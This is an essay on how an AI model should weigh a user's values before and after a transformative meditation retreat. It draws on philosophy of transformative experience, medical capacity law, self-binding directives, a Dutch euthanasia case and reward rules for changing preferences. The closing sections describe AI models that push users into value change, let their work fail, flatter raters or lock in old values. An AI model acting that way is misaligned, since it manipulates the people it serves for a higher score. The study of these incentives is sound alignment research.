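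Counting everyone who has lived in both states might not settle the argument either. Committed meditators could say that those who left never got far enough to know what they were giving up, and those who left could say that committed meditators have forgotten what ordinary ambition and attachment are like. Each group would be using Mill's condition about capacity to disqualify the other, and a majority vote can't resolve that dispute because we would first have to decide whose votes count.

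### Why she couldn't have judged beforehand

If the later Lena's judgment is suspect, the assistant might prefer the judgment she would have made before she left. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't make an informed choice of this kind beforehand. *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014), begins with an offer to become a vampire, permanently and without pain. All your friends have accepted. They say that they would never go back, that life has a meaning it never had before, and that they can't explain it to a mere human.

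An experience like this teaches a person what it is like, which she couldn't have learned otherwise, and changes her core preferences. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both. Tasting durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit, does only the first, while becoming a parent, in Paul's view, typically does both.

Each change causes trouble for the standard theory of rational choice, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A gambler with an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 can expect to gain 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50. To do the same sum for a life of meditation, the earlier Lena would have had to put a value on something she couldn't imagine. Even if someone had told her the right number, she would have had to decide whose number it was. Suppose the earlier Lena rates the project at 8 and full-time practice at 2, while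 the later Lena rates them at 3 and 9. The theory tells the first to stay and the second to go, and it doesn't say which ratings to use. (Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted sum of the ratings of a person's past, present and future selves.)

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects their replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives someone at least some idea of parenthood. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into but nobody can describe, and argue that it would be perfectly rational to look. But Sarah Moss gives a reason to be careful with other people's reports. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may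 decline one can't assume that she has a one-in-two chance of finding childbirth miraculous. Likewise, Lena could learn little from a high rate of satisfaction among monks unless she knew she resembled them.

Paul accepts that such evidence is worth having but thinks it leaves out what people most want to know, which is what the new life would be like for them. Paul advises people to ask instead whether they want to discover who they will become. This makes sense for a retreat, but not for everything that might follow from it. Wanting to find out who she will become is a poor reason for Lena to leave colleagues who depend on her, and it can't help her choose between two lives that would both transform her.

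Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about such choices before Paul, thought people could make them reasonably even if they couldn't make them rationally. They can take smaller steps and keep the option of turning back, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Meditators can similarly go on short retreats before long ones, as the centre in Conklin and colleagues' study required.

Paul's argument takes away much of the earlier Lena's authority on what a contemplative life would be like for her, without giving that authority to the later Lena. Paul thinks it would be a mistake to rely only on the vampires' enthusiasm, because they now have the preferences of vampires. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) also points out that transformation can be bad or mixed as well as good, and that it can come from affliction.

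### A version of Lena who knows everything

Someone who knew both lives fully but had been altered by neither would be a better judge than either Lena. Several philosophers define a person's good by what such a judge would say. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete knowledge of himself and his situation and faultless reasoning, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. So clear liquids are good for Lonnie, even though he finds the thought of them unpleasant.

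Railton gives a person A an ideal counterpart, A+, and asks what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were about to take A's place. This can differ from what A+ wants for himself. For instance, A+ has no use for more information but would want A to get some. This approach is attractive in Lena's case because neither the earlier nor the later Lena gains or loses authority from when she lived. Each is right to the extent that she agrees with Lena-Plus.

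But Lena-Plus might give two answers. In a footnote, Railton says that what is good for a person at a given time depends on the facts about her then, and sets aside how her interests evolve. If the retreat changed what Lena is capable of enjoying, the project may have been good for her in January and monastic life may be good for her in June. January Lena and June Lena would then each be right about their own time. This would support acting on her present wishes, as long as the change will last, but it can't show whether the change itself was good for her.

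Railton also warns that giving someone all the information may disturb her psychology and so change the interests one is trying to discover. The disturbance is probably slight when she learns facts about dehydration, but it could be most of the effect when she meditates, because the only way for Lena to know vividly what it is like to have no sense of self may be to lose it for a while.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) defends the reason for consulting a better-informed self. If someone wants a thing only because she has a false picture of it, her desire isn't for the thing as it is. This applies to both Lenas, since the earlier one might have rejected a caricature of monastic life and the later one may be rejecting a caricature of her old job.

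Yet Sobel was also an early critic of the idea that one adviser could know every possible life from the inside. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he gives the example of a first kiss. The adviser has to know what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like, but can experience only one of them as a first kiss. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the writer gwern, describes two solutions that Sobel considers. The adviser could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then the earlier lives would affect how the adviser experienced the later ones. Or the adviser could forget each life before starting the next. Each life would then be judged without the influence of the others, but the judgements might conflict, and there would have to be some way to combine them.

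In 1995, Connie Rosati raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One is that people may not care what their ideal adviser wants, because an adviser who understood every option would need emotional capacities that they lack. If someone hates chocolate, the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself give her no reason to order a chocolate pie. The earlier Lena could say the same about advice from a version of herself who loves silence.

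Rosati's other objection is that there may be no such adviser. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because neither flavour changes the person tasting it. But a person has to be sympathetic to fully appreciate a life of close sympathy with others, and insensitive to fully appreciate a life of stubborn insensitivity. An adviser who could become both kinds of person would have no settled character from which to prefer one life. Likewise, Lena-Plus would have to feel the full pull of ambition and also the full peace of not wanting anything. If she then says that peace is better, it is fair to ask whether she is judging as the ambitious woman or as the one who wants nothing.

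Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that the theory could require less, such as an adviser who knows as much as the person herself is capable of knowing. Similarly, Gwern's main complaint about Sobel is that the argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. A commenter on the post adds that if equally well-informed versions of a person recommend different lives, those lives may be incomparable. These replies rescue a modest version of the theory, which is enough to show that Lonnie shouldn't drink the milk. But well-informed versions of Lena might well disagree about her choice.

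People also have to decide what counts as an ideal adviser before they can consult one. *On the limits of idealized values* lists possible improvements such as vivid acquaintance with the facts, a long process of reflection and the removal of biases. A Buddhist could count craving as a bias, and a Lena-Plus without craving would very likely side with the later Lena. A sceptic could instead count the afterglow of a retreat as a bias. Each would get the answer they wanted because they had included it in their description of the adviser.

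### The nobleman's promise

The earlier Lena might have a claim that doesn't depend on being the better judge. The best-known example is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) retells part of it. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. If he loses his ideals, she is to think that he no longer exists and to regard the man who asks as "only his corrupted later self".

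His ideals do fade, and he asks her to revoke the document. She believes that the man she made the promise to is gone, and that nobody else can release her from it.

Many people feel that the wife in Parfit's case should keep her word. But suppose a young conservative nobleman fears he will become a socialist, and makes his wife promise never to let him give his land away. Ten years later, moved by the peasants' poverty, he begs her to let him do it. Far fewer people would want her to refuse, even though she made the same kind of promise to his earlier self. Parfit's case seems to owe much of its force to the young socialist's ideals and to the suspicion that wealth will corrupt him.

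Parfit's view of personal identity doesn't clearly favour the earlier self, either. Parfit thinks what matters is how strongly a person's memories, intentions and character connect her to her earlier self, which is a matter of degree. Parfit (1973) concludes that when these connections are weak, past commitments bind less. If the older nobleman really is someone else, it is hard to see why a young man who no longer exists should dispose of the older man's estates. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that Parfit's world might be much harder to live in than he allows. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, replies to Parfit that people have practical reasons to regard their future selves as the same agent, whatever the metaphysics. If she is right, the Lena who gave the instructions and the Lena who withdraws them are one agent, and people can normally withdraw their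 own instructions.

The greatest weakness of the earlier self's claim is that it would also rule out growing up. A boy of 14 may think that adults who care about mortgages and sleep have betrayed everything that matters, and may make his best friend swear to stop him from becoming one. If his dread alone gave him authority over the change, the friend would have to keep interfering for the next thirty years. Such a promise therefore needs a further justification, such as good evidence that the change will come from a corrupting influence. The nobleman could cite the effect of money on people's opinions as evidence.

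Lena didn't even make that kind of promise. She asked the assistant to hold her to the work when she got discouraged, and said nothing about what to do if she came to believe that the work was a mistake. The assistant would be stretching her words if it used them as the nobleman's wife uses his. (Doctors face a harder version of this problem when a patient wrote down her wishes in advance.)

### Working towards a value

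So far the two Lenas have been rivals, with the retreat as a sharp break between them. The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people usually acquire new values more gradually. In a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, Thomason says that prospective parents don't step off a cliff. They watch other people's children, read, daydream and lose their nerve, and have already changed a good deal by the time they decide.

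Callard calls this process aspiration, and in *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) she states a dilemma it has to avoid. If someone's new values follow from those she already has, she isn't really changing. If they don't, it is hard to see how the change could be her own doing. Callard answers this with proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons that aim at a value the person only partly grasps. For example, a woman taking a wine course may not yet taste what the teacher is talking about, but she drinks attentively because she trusts that there is something to taste. She knows that her present reason is a poor version of the one she hopes to have later.

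This is different from satisfying a desire she already had. Callard argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that someone's reasons for learning to value something new can't be derived from her present desires, however carefully she reasons. An adviser who worked only from what the earlier Lena wanted could therefore miss the point of her retreat. Callard also thinks that Paul's advice, to choose for the sake of discovery, gives people no way to prefer one discovery to another. Someone who aspires has at least a rough idea of what she is trying to become.

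A committed meditator fits this account well. She may meditate every morning for years with little result, guided by teachers and friends who seem to have something she lacks, and feel torn between meditation and her career. If she eventually cares less about success, her earlier self helped to bring that about. The assistant then wouldn't have to choose between her earlier and later selves, because the earlier one already wanted the change. Someone who goes on retreat to sleep better and comes home without her old ambitions never worked toward losing them. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) lists both the Buddha and the Apostle Paul among people who probably had transformative experiences. In the traditional stories, the Buddha had spent years searching for what he found, while Paul was on his way to arrest Christians when he was converted.

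A change that takes someone by surprise can still be a good one, and few Christians think less of Paul's conversion because it surprised him. The person can also make the change her own afterwards, by living with it for a few years and seeing whether it holds up. But she can't say that her earlier self wanted it.

Aspiration doesn't guarantee a good result either. A history of aspiration shows that a change was partly the person's own work, but she may still have been wrong to want it. The young American who believed he had to sacrifice himself for mankind was on his fourth retreat and trying harder than ever. People also work patiently towards values that turn out to be empty or cruel, and recruits to a cult may have the kind of half-formed trust in their teachers that Callard describes.

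It also supports only the change she was working towards. Suppose the assistant's notes show that Lena had meditated daily for four years and often said she wanted to stop measuring herself by how many clinics had signed up. If she no longer cares about the number, she has got what she worked for. But if she also no longer cares whether the patients in those clinics get decent treatment, nothing in the notes suggests she was ever working towards that.

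## What do doctors and courts do when a patient's earlier and later wishes conflict?

When a patient asks for one thing and later for the opposite, doctors have to choose which request to follow, and a court may have to decide whether they chose rightly. Doctors usually start by assessing whether the patient can still make the decision herself, which is easier to establish than whether she is deciding wisely.

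### The test of capacity

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it is needed. A doctor who doubts that a patient has it checks whether she can understand and weigh the relevant information, foresee the consequences of her choice, and settle on an option. The test concerns how she decides, whatever she chooses. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion because of his faith. If he understands that he will die without the blood, the decision is his, even if his doctors think he is giving up his life needlessly.

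Assessors sometimes confuse a patient's ability to decide with the danger his decisions put him in. Vellinga and Ederveen (2004), in *Wilsbekwaamheid*, describe this happening in two capacity assessments of a 35-year-old man with diabetes, a drinking problem, and dementia after a coma caused by low blood sugar. A dangerous choice is a good reason to check someone's capacity carefully, but it doesn't show that he lacks it. Lena could have full capacity and still give away her savings.

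Capacity also varies with the decision and the time of day. A patient who can't understand a complex medical choice may still be able to choose her dinner or appoint someone to decide for her (Pope 2023, *Advance Directives*). She may also have capacity in the morning but not in the afternoon. Doctors should therefore restore her capacity if they can, and then ask her what she wants.

Other people decide for her only when that fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, by the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, sets out the usual order. Carers follow an advance directive, the instructions the patient left while she had capacity. If there is none, they use "substituted judgment", which means working out what she would have chosen, based on her past values and decisions. If they know too little for that, they do what is best for her. An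 assistant that infers Lena's wishes from six years of notes is doing something close to substituted judgment, which doctors use only for patients who can't decide for themselves.

### A man with two settings

Deep brain stimulation, which delivers current through electrodes implanted in the brain, can relieve the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who became manic because of the stimulation. Three years after his operation he was behaving chaotically, had grandiose ideas and had run up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood, insight and judgment returned to normal, but he could no longer leave his bed. No setting in between gave him both movement and judgment.

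The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, with a clear mind, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward with stimulation, manic but reasonably able to move and look after himself. His doctors considered him competent while the stimulation was off, and in that state he chose stimulation and the ward. He was then legally committed there, as he had chosen.

The unstimulated state had authority because he could weigh his options in it, not because it was the earlier or more natural one.

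The philosopher Kraemer suggests that the patient may have made this choice because he felt more authentic with the stimulation on. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) calls this speculative because it rests on an interpretation of the case rather than on anything the patient said. He may have made the choice just because he wanted to be able to walk.

Leentjens, the case report's lead author, later returned to the case with the ethicists Horstkötter and de Wert in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017). They point out that divorce and bereavement also change people's understanding of who they are. They think the important question is whether a patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. But a manic man may well find mania liberating and then be appalled by it once the stimulator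 is off, so someone still has to decide which state to ask him in.

That decision gave his doctors unusual power, because the setting they chose might also have determined his answer. They needed a reason for preferring one state that didn't depend on what he was likely to say in it, and his capacity to make decisions in that state was such a reason. An assistant that consulted whichever version of Lena agreed with it would have no reason of that kind.

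### Asking in advance to be overruled

Many people with bipolar disorder have had their wishes reverse several times as episodes of mania or depression come and go. Some want to plan for this with a self-binding directive, which *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) defines as a document in which someone consents in advance to involuntary admission and treatment during future crises. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. These directives usually apply to people who have lost capacity, whereas Parfit's nobleman wanted his wife to overrule his later self, who could still think clearly.

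*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) draws on a survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder. Of these, 77% said it was a good idea for an advance plan to hold even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. The researchers then analysed the reasons given by 565 respondents, who could each give more than one.

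| Reason or concern | In favour (463 people) | Unsure (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking when unwell is still valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as getting treatment or lowering the risk of suicide | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Loss of rights or respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Problems with drafting or using the plan | 14% | 97% | 51% |

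Most supporters based their case on their own judgment rather than on danger. One described being "a different person with different thoughts, feelings and reactions" when depressed or manic. Many doubters worried that a plan would go out of date because someone might change her mind while well and forget to rewrite it.

A few opponents rejected the idea that their well selves should be in charge. One enjoyed being manic, felt happy and productive, and said the most destructive behaviour came with depression. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a United Nations body, goes further and wants to abolish both involuntary treatment and mental capacity assessments. It also says everyone with a disability has the right to plan ahead. Gergel and colleagues reply that a self-binding directive is one way to exercise that right.

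Of those in favour of self-binding, 36% had been detained under mental health law and so knew compulsion first-hand, compared with 25% of those opposed, though a difference of this size could be chance. Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019), who first reported the survey in *Why have I not been told about this?*, also found more interest in self-binding among people who had experienced compulsory treatment and those who trusted mental health services.

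But only about 6% of the people on the charity mailing list completed the survey, and those who did were probably unusually interested in planning ahead. Most were presumably well at the time, so they were choosing to give priority to the wishes they have when well. People in the middle of a manic episode might have answered differently. The result is still persuasive because these people have repeatedly acted on the wishes they had when ill, recovered, and had to live with the debts or injuries.

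Gergel and colleagues also found that most respondents seemed to expect a directive to take effect only once the illness had impaired their capacity. Some scholars have proposed looser rules, under which a directive could apply whenever there is enough risk, whenever a person's present wishes depart from her long-term values, or regardless of her capacity. A rule based on long-term values would let others overrule almost anyone who had changed a great deal, including a convert who could explain her reasons well.

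### Dworkin's case for the earlier self

People with dementia don't usually recover and look back, but Dworkin argued that carers should still follow patients' earlier decisions. He thought autonomy matters because it lets each person shape her whole life by her own values, including the part in which she can no longer decide. Another view is that we respect people's choices because they usually know what is good for them. That view would give little weight to an earlier decision about dementia, because people are poor judges of conditions they have never been in. Dworkin rejected it because we also let people smoke when they themselves think they would be better off stopping.

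To show which changes of mind count, Dworkin returned to the Jehovah's Witness. Suppose he signs a document refusing transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he then needs blood and asks for it with a clear head because he wants to live, Dworkin would give it to him, even if everyone is sure that he will be horrified tomorrow. But if an accident has left him both needing blood and deranged, and he will be horrified once he recovers his senses, Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood he asks for would violate his autonomy. He will feel the same regret in both cases, so the difference is whether he was still in charge of his life when he changed his mind.

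In later work Dworkin added that following the earlier decision is better for the patient. He distinguished experiential interests, in enjoying oneself and not suffering, from critical interests, in the things one values coming about. A child's interest in playing with dolls is experiential and ends when the child stops enjoying them. But a sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival even after his death. Dworkin held that someone who thinks it degrading to live without her intellect has a critical interest in not living that way, and that she keeps this interest after she has forgotten it.

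The hard case is Margo, a woman with dementia whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people the student had known. If Margo had asked, while competent, for her life to be ended if she developed dementia, Dworkin's argument would support ending it.

### Replies on behalf of the present patient

The law professor Rebecca Dresser objected that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future. It may be sad that Margo's old wishes go unfulfilled, but a carer can no longer satisfy the woman who had them. Dresser also doubted that someone who has changed so drastically is still the person who signed the directive. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) concludes that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) adds that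 ending the life of a patient whose present well-being isn't clearly under threat would conflict with what society owes to people with disabilities.

Dworkin has a fair answer to the point about time, since people do keep promises to the dead. Jaworska's more damaging objection, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), is that many people with dementia can still form critical interests. The Stanford entry distinguishes the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value in a complicated world, which Dworkin treated as one. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's may be too confused to arrange a visit from her daughter but still care deeply about her family. If she once prized independence above everything and now prizes her family, Jaworska would let her present values decide and have her carers help her act on them.

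Much then depends on what counts as valuing. *The problem of value change* (2024) reports that Jongsma and colleagues distinguish passing wishes from preferences based on values developed over time, and doubt that people with dementia can form new preferences of the second kind. The paper agrees with Jaworska that this doubt is too hasty, because a person can judge what is best for herself even when her memory is poor.

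All three positions would leave Lena in charge of her own life, provided that she has capacity, because she can enjoy things, care about things and act on what she cares about. However, Dworkin suggested that a demented person may have lost the capacity for autonomy if his choices are "radically discontinuous with the values of his previous life". If that test applied to everyone, it would disqualify every sincere convert, which is a problem for Lena. It makes more sense as a warning sign in people whose minds are already failing. Dworkin mainly looked for the ability to fit decisions into a life with some coherent shape, which monks and nuns plainly have.

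### The Dutch ruling

Dutch courts ruled on the case of a patient who had left a written request for euthanasia. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, call her Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. When she received the same diagnosis in 2012, she asked in writing for euthanasia if she could no longer live at home with her husband. In 2015 she confirmed the request but changed one sentence to say she wanted euthanasia "when I deem the time is right".

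She entered a nursing home in March 2016. She was mostly anxious, angry or in despair, and at night she banged on doors looking for her husband. About twenty times a day, she told the staff that she wanted to die. But the doctor, Marinou Arends, asked her three times whether she wanted help to die, and she never said yes. Once she replied that this would be going too far.

Arends consulted two independent physicians, the care team and the family, and they all agreed to go ahead. Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her. While Arends was injecting the coma-inducing drug, Mrs Cornel half rose, and her son-in-law laid her back down. Prosecutors charged Arends with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder. A district court acquitted her in 2019.

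The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the acquittal. It ruled that an earlier written request can replace a present one if it specifically covers advanced dementia, and that doctors may interpret it using what else they know about the patient's intentions. Doctors must also be satisfied that she is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. They can't follow the request if her behaviour or words show that her condition isn't the one she described.

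*Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020) explains that a patient who changes her mind while competent has withdrawn her directive. Once she is no longer competent, signs of a will to live rule out euthanasia, and she can't qualify if she seems content. A Dutch doctor therefore couldn't euthanize Margo, though Dworkin's argument would allow it.

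The court accepted that Mrs Cornel's written request made euthanasia possible but also required visible suffering, so her earlier wishes didn't simply override her later ones. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (2026), a study of 14 such cases, found that those involved tried to reconcile the patient's past decision with what the patient now expressed and the suffering they could observe.

Mrs Cornel's words didn't fit this scheme well. Wijsbek and Nys say that she no longer understood what euthanasia was, so her refusals couldn't cancel her request. By the same reasoning, her daily pleas to die couldn't confirm it and were evidence only of her misery. Wijsbek and Nys support the verdict, but they admit they sympathize with people repelled by the killing of a conscious woman who didn't know what was happening.

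### Where a meditator differs

Lena can withdraw her own instructions, which Mrs Cornel couldn't do. Wijsbek and Nys quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh on this difference. Saul revoked his old values when he became Paul, but a person with dementia hasn't revoked hers. They have only "disappeared beyond the horizon", so they still apply to her. If Lena has thought about the clinics and decided that other people should build their software, she is like Paul. If she can't say why she ever cared about them, she may have lost a value without rejecting it. She could still leave the project, because she has capacity either way, but the assistant would have a better reason to remind her what used to matter to her and ask again.

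Doctors would also want more than a record of her character before they overruled her. For Dworkin, an earlier decision binds carers only if the patient actually made it with her present circumstances in mind. It isn't enough that refusing would be more like her. Lena knew that a three-month retreat might change her, but she left no instruction for that case, and a confident inference from six years of notes can't take its place. (Whether an assistant should obey such an instruction is a separate problem.)

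The assistant also couldn't refuse just because it expects her to regret it. If it weighs only the chance of regret, it will treat her like the deranged Jehovah's Witness, when she may be more like the one who changed his mind with a clear head. It can tell her what it expects and suggest she wait a month. If she understands the risk and still says no, medical practice would normally leave the decision to her.

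But she needs capacity for each decision, and giving away her savings requires her to understand more than choosing a monastery does. She has to understand that she won't get the money back and that she may need it later, for example to pay a dentist. If she answers that there is no self to have toothache, the assistant has reason to doubt that she is weighing what she would lose at all. The young man who refused to enter the hospital because he thought the trip was a set-up would probably have failed a similar test.

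The bipolar cases are a limited guide here because they depend on people recovering. The well self has authority partly because, after each episode, she can look at the damage and confirm that she would want to be stopped next time. Some meditators never return to their earlier state, so Lena may never return to hers and judge what the assistant did. If the change lasts, the assistant can only ask the Lena who has the new values. She is likely to approve of them, just as people with bipolar disorder mostly side with their well selves when they are well.

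Capacity is also a low standard. A person who has it can weigh her options, but she may not give each the right weight. The man on the balcony was fully aware when he chose to let the energy move him, and in the calm years that followed he could probably have passed an ordinary test of capacity on most subjects. A doctor who accepts a competent patient's refusal complies with it without deferring to her judgment.

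## What would each rule for learning values do with a person who has changed?

A doctor who hears a request like Lena's can talk to her before deciding, but the designers of a value learner have to decide beforehand. Training an AI system means scoring its behaviour, and somebody has to choose whose satisfaction counts towards the score. They face this choice even if Lena has capacity. Even with proof that she is well and an exact record of what she valued before the retreat and what she values now, her assistant needs a rule for what to do when the two conflict.

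Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight such rules in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They assume that the machine has full information about the person's values at every stage and about how its actions would change them. No real assistant has this much information, but the assumption means that any remaining problem comes from the rule rather than from poor information.

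### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually model planning as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the machine takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A single reward function, which never changes, scores each move. The machine looks for the policy (a way of choosing actions) with the highest expected total score.

Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

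- S, the states the world can be in
- Θ, the states of mind the person can come to be in, each written θ
- A, the actions open to the machine
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world and the person end up in s′ and θ′, given where they were and what the machine did
- R(θ; s, a, s′), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to a move

The machine's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world. A person in one state of mind can also score what happens to her in another. For example, the earlier Lena has an opinion about life in a monastery, and the later Lena has one about her years on the project.

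The states of mind in Θ include beliefs and moods as well as values, because all three affect how people score things. The model therefore doesn't separate changed feelings from changed preferences.

Designers would still have to choose between the two Lenas if they used a single reward function that treated her state of mind as one more fact about the world, because they would have to decide which state of mind to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues point out that the obvious choice, her state of mind at the time, is itself one of the eight rules, and one of the riskier ones.

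### Pushing Lena into practice

Before the retreat, the assistant could either leave Lena alone or push her into full-time practice. It might push by praising meditation whenever she is tired, booking retreats and letting the project's problems pile up. If it leaves her alone, she keeps her earlier values. If it pushes, she resents the first step, and after that she has her later values permanently. The scores below are invented.

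| | Score by her earlier values | Score by her later values |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone, each step | 6 | 2 |
| Pushed, first step | −5 | 9 |
| Pushed, each later step | 0 | 9 |

Over ten steps, leaving her alone is worth 60 by her earlier values and 20 by her later ones, while the push is worth −5 by her earlier values and 90 by her later ones. No policy is best by both sets of values, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

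Three of their rules differ only in whose values supply the scores:

initial reward = Σ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

real-time reward = Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

final reward = Σ R(θ_H; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here H is the number of steps, θₜ is her state of mind at step t, and each sum runs from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

Under initial reward, the assistant scores everything by the values Lena starts with. Leaving her alone scores 60 and pushing her scores −5, so the assistant leaves her alone.

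Under real-time reward, she scores each step by the values she has at the time. The push loses 5 points while she still has her earlier values, then earns 9 points in each of the remaining nine steps, for a total of 76. Leaving her alone earns 60, so the assistant pushes her.

Final reward uses the values she ends up with to score all ten steps, including the one she resented. Pushing her earns 90 and not pushing her earns 60, so the assistant again pushes her.

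Each rule sounds reasonable on its own. Real-time reward scores each moment by the values the person has at that moment. Final reward scores everything by the values she ends up with, when she has the benefit of hindsight. Initial reward uses only the values she started with, which seems safe because an assistant that ignores her later values has no obvious reason to tamper with them.

Carroll and colleagues argue that versions of all three rules are also in use, though the match is only approximate. Recommendation systems trained to get clicks over time come close to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers resembles final reward, because the rater judges each answer after it has affected her, which could help explain why chatbots flatter people. Learning a user's wishes once and then training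 a system to satisfy them resembles initial reward.

The assistant's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Over four steps, real-time reward gives 22 for pushing Lena and 24 for leaving her alone. Over five steps it gives 31 and 30, so an assistant that plans one step further will push her. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which the person can change only once and can't change back. An assistant that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will change her if her average score afterwards would be higher than the best average she could have without the change.

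Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable fix. Clickbait scores well immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will keep serving it.

### When she changes by herself

Now suppose the assistant did nothing and Lena went on retreat by her own choice after step one. For the remaining nine steps, the assistant can keep serving the project or help her practise. By her earlier values, serving the project is worth 54 and helping her practise is worth 0. By her later values, serving the project is worth 18 and helping her practise is worth 81.

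The assistant therefore keeps serving the project under initial reward, 54 against 0. It follows her under real-time reward, 81 against 18, and also under final reward.

Initial reward protects whatever Lena valued when the assistant started learning, not something special about her earlier self, which makes its resistance to change harder to defend. If she had bought a new assistant on the day she came home, it would have treated her changed values as the initial ones. If her clarity then faded after three months, that assistant would have a reason to bring it back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning her values every few months might not help, because if the assistant has kept them from changing, she may sincerely say that she wants to keep them.

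Initial reward doesn't reliably stop an assistant from changing people, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but hates it once he becomes one. A poet's life scores well by his initial values, so the assistant pushes him into it and keeps him there while he rates each step at −10. The same could happen to someone who aspires to enlightenment as the greatest possible achievement. Full-time practice would score highly by her initial values, so the assistant would keep her at it long after practice had ended that ambition and left her bored.

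The table shows the results for all eight rules. The first score in each pair is for the push or for helping her practise.

| Rule | Whose values count | Does the assistant push her? | What does it do if she changes by herself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | No (−5 against 60) | Serves the project (0 against 54) |
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each step | Yes (76 against 60) | Helps her practise (81 against 18) |
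| Final reward | Those she ends with | Yes (90 against 60) | Helps her practise (81 against 18) |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the assistant | No (−5 against 60) | Helps her practise (81 against 18) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each step, but the assistant may not alter how they develop | No | Helps her practise, if helping doesn't change her further |
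| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | No (−5 against 6) | Helps her practise (9 against 2) |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | No | Depends on what counts as doing nothing |

Privileged reward leaves the designer to decide which values count. The designer might pick Lena's extrapolated volition, meaning what she would want if she knew more, thought longer and were more like the person she wishes to be. The natural shifts rule, the constrained rule and the myopic rule do best in this example because they leave her alone unless she has changed, and then follow her new values.

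These rules do less well in other cases. Myopic reward has the clickbait problem. The natural shifts rule would also make the assistant push Derek into poetry, because without the assistant he would have kept longing to be a poet. Neither the natural shifts rule nor the constrained rule gives an assistant credit for helping someone outgrow bad values, though a person who has spent years hating herself might need that help.

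### Rewarding an assistant for contentment

Real-time and final reward suit Lena when she has changed by herself, but they make the assistant push her to change when she hasn't. Both happen because nine contented steps earn 81 points, however she came to be content. A designer who switches to one of these rules because initial reward sticks too rigidly to a person's original values also gives the assistant a reason to make people easy to please.

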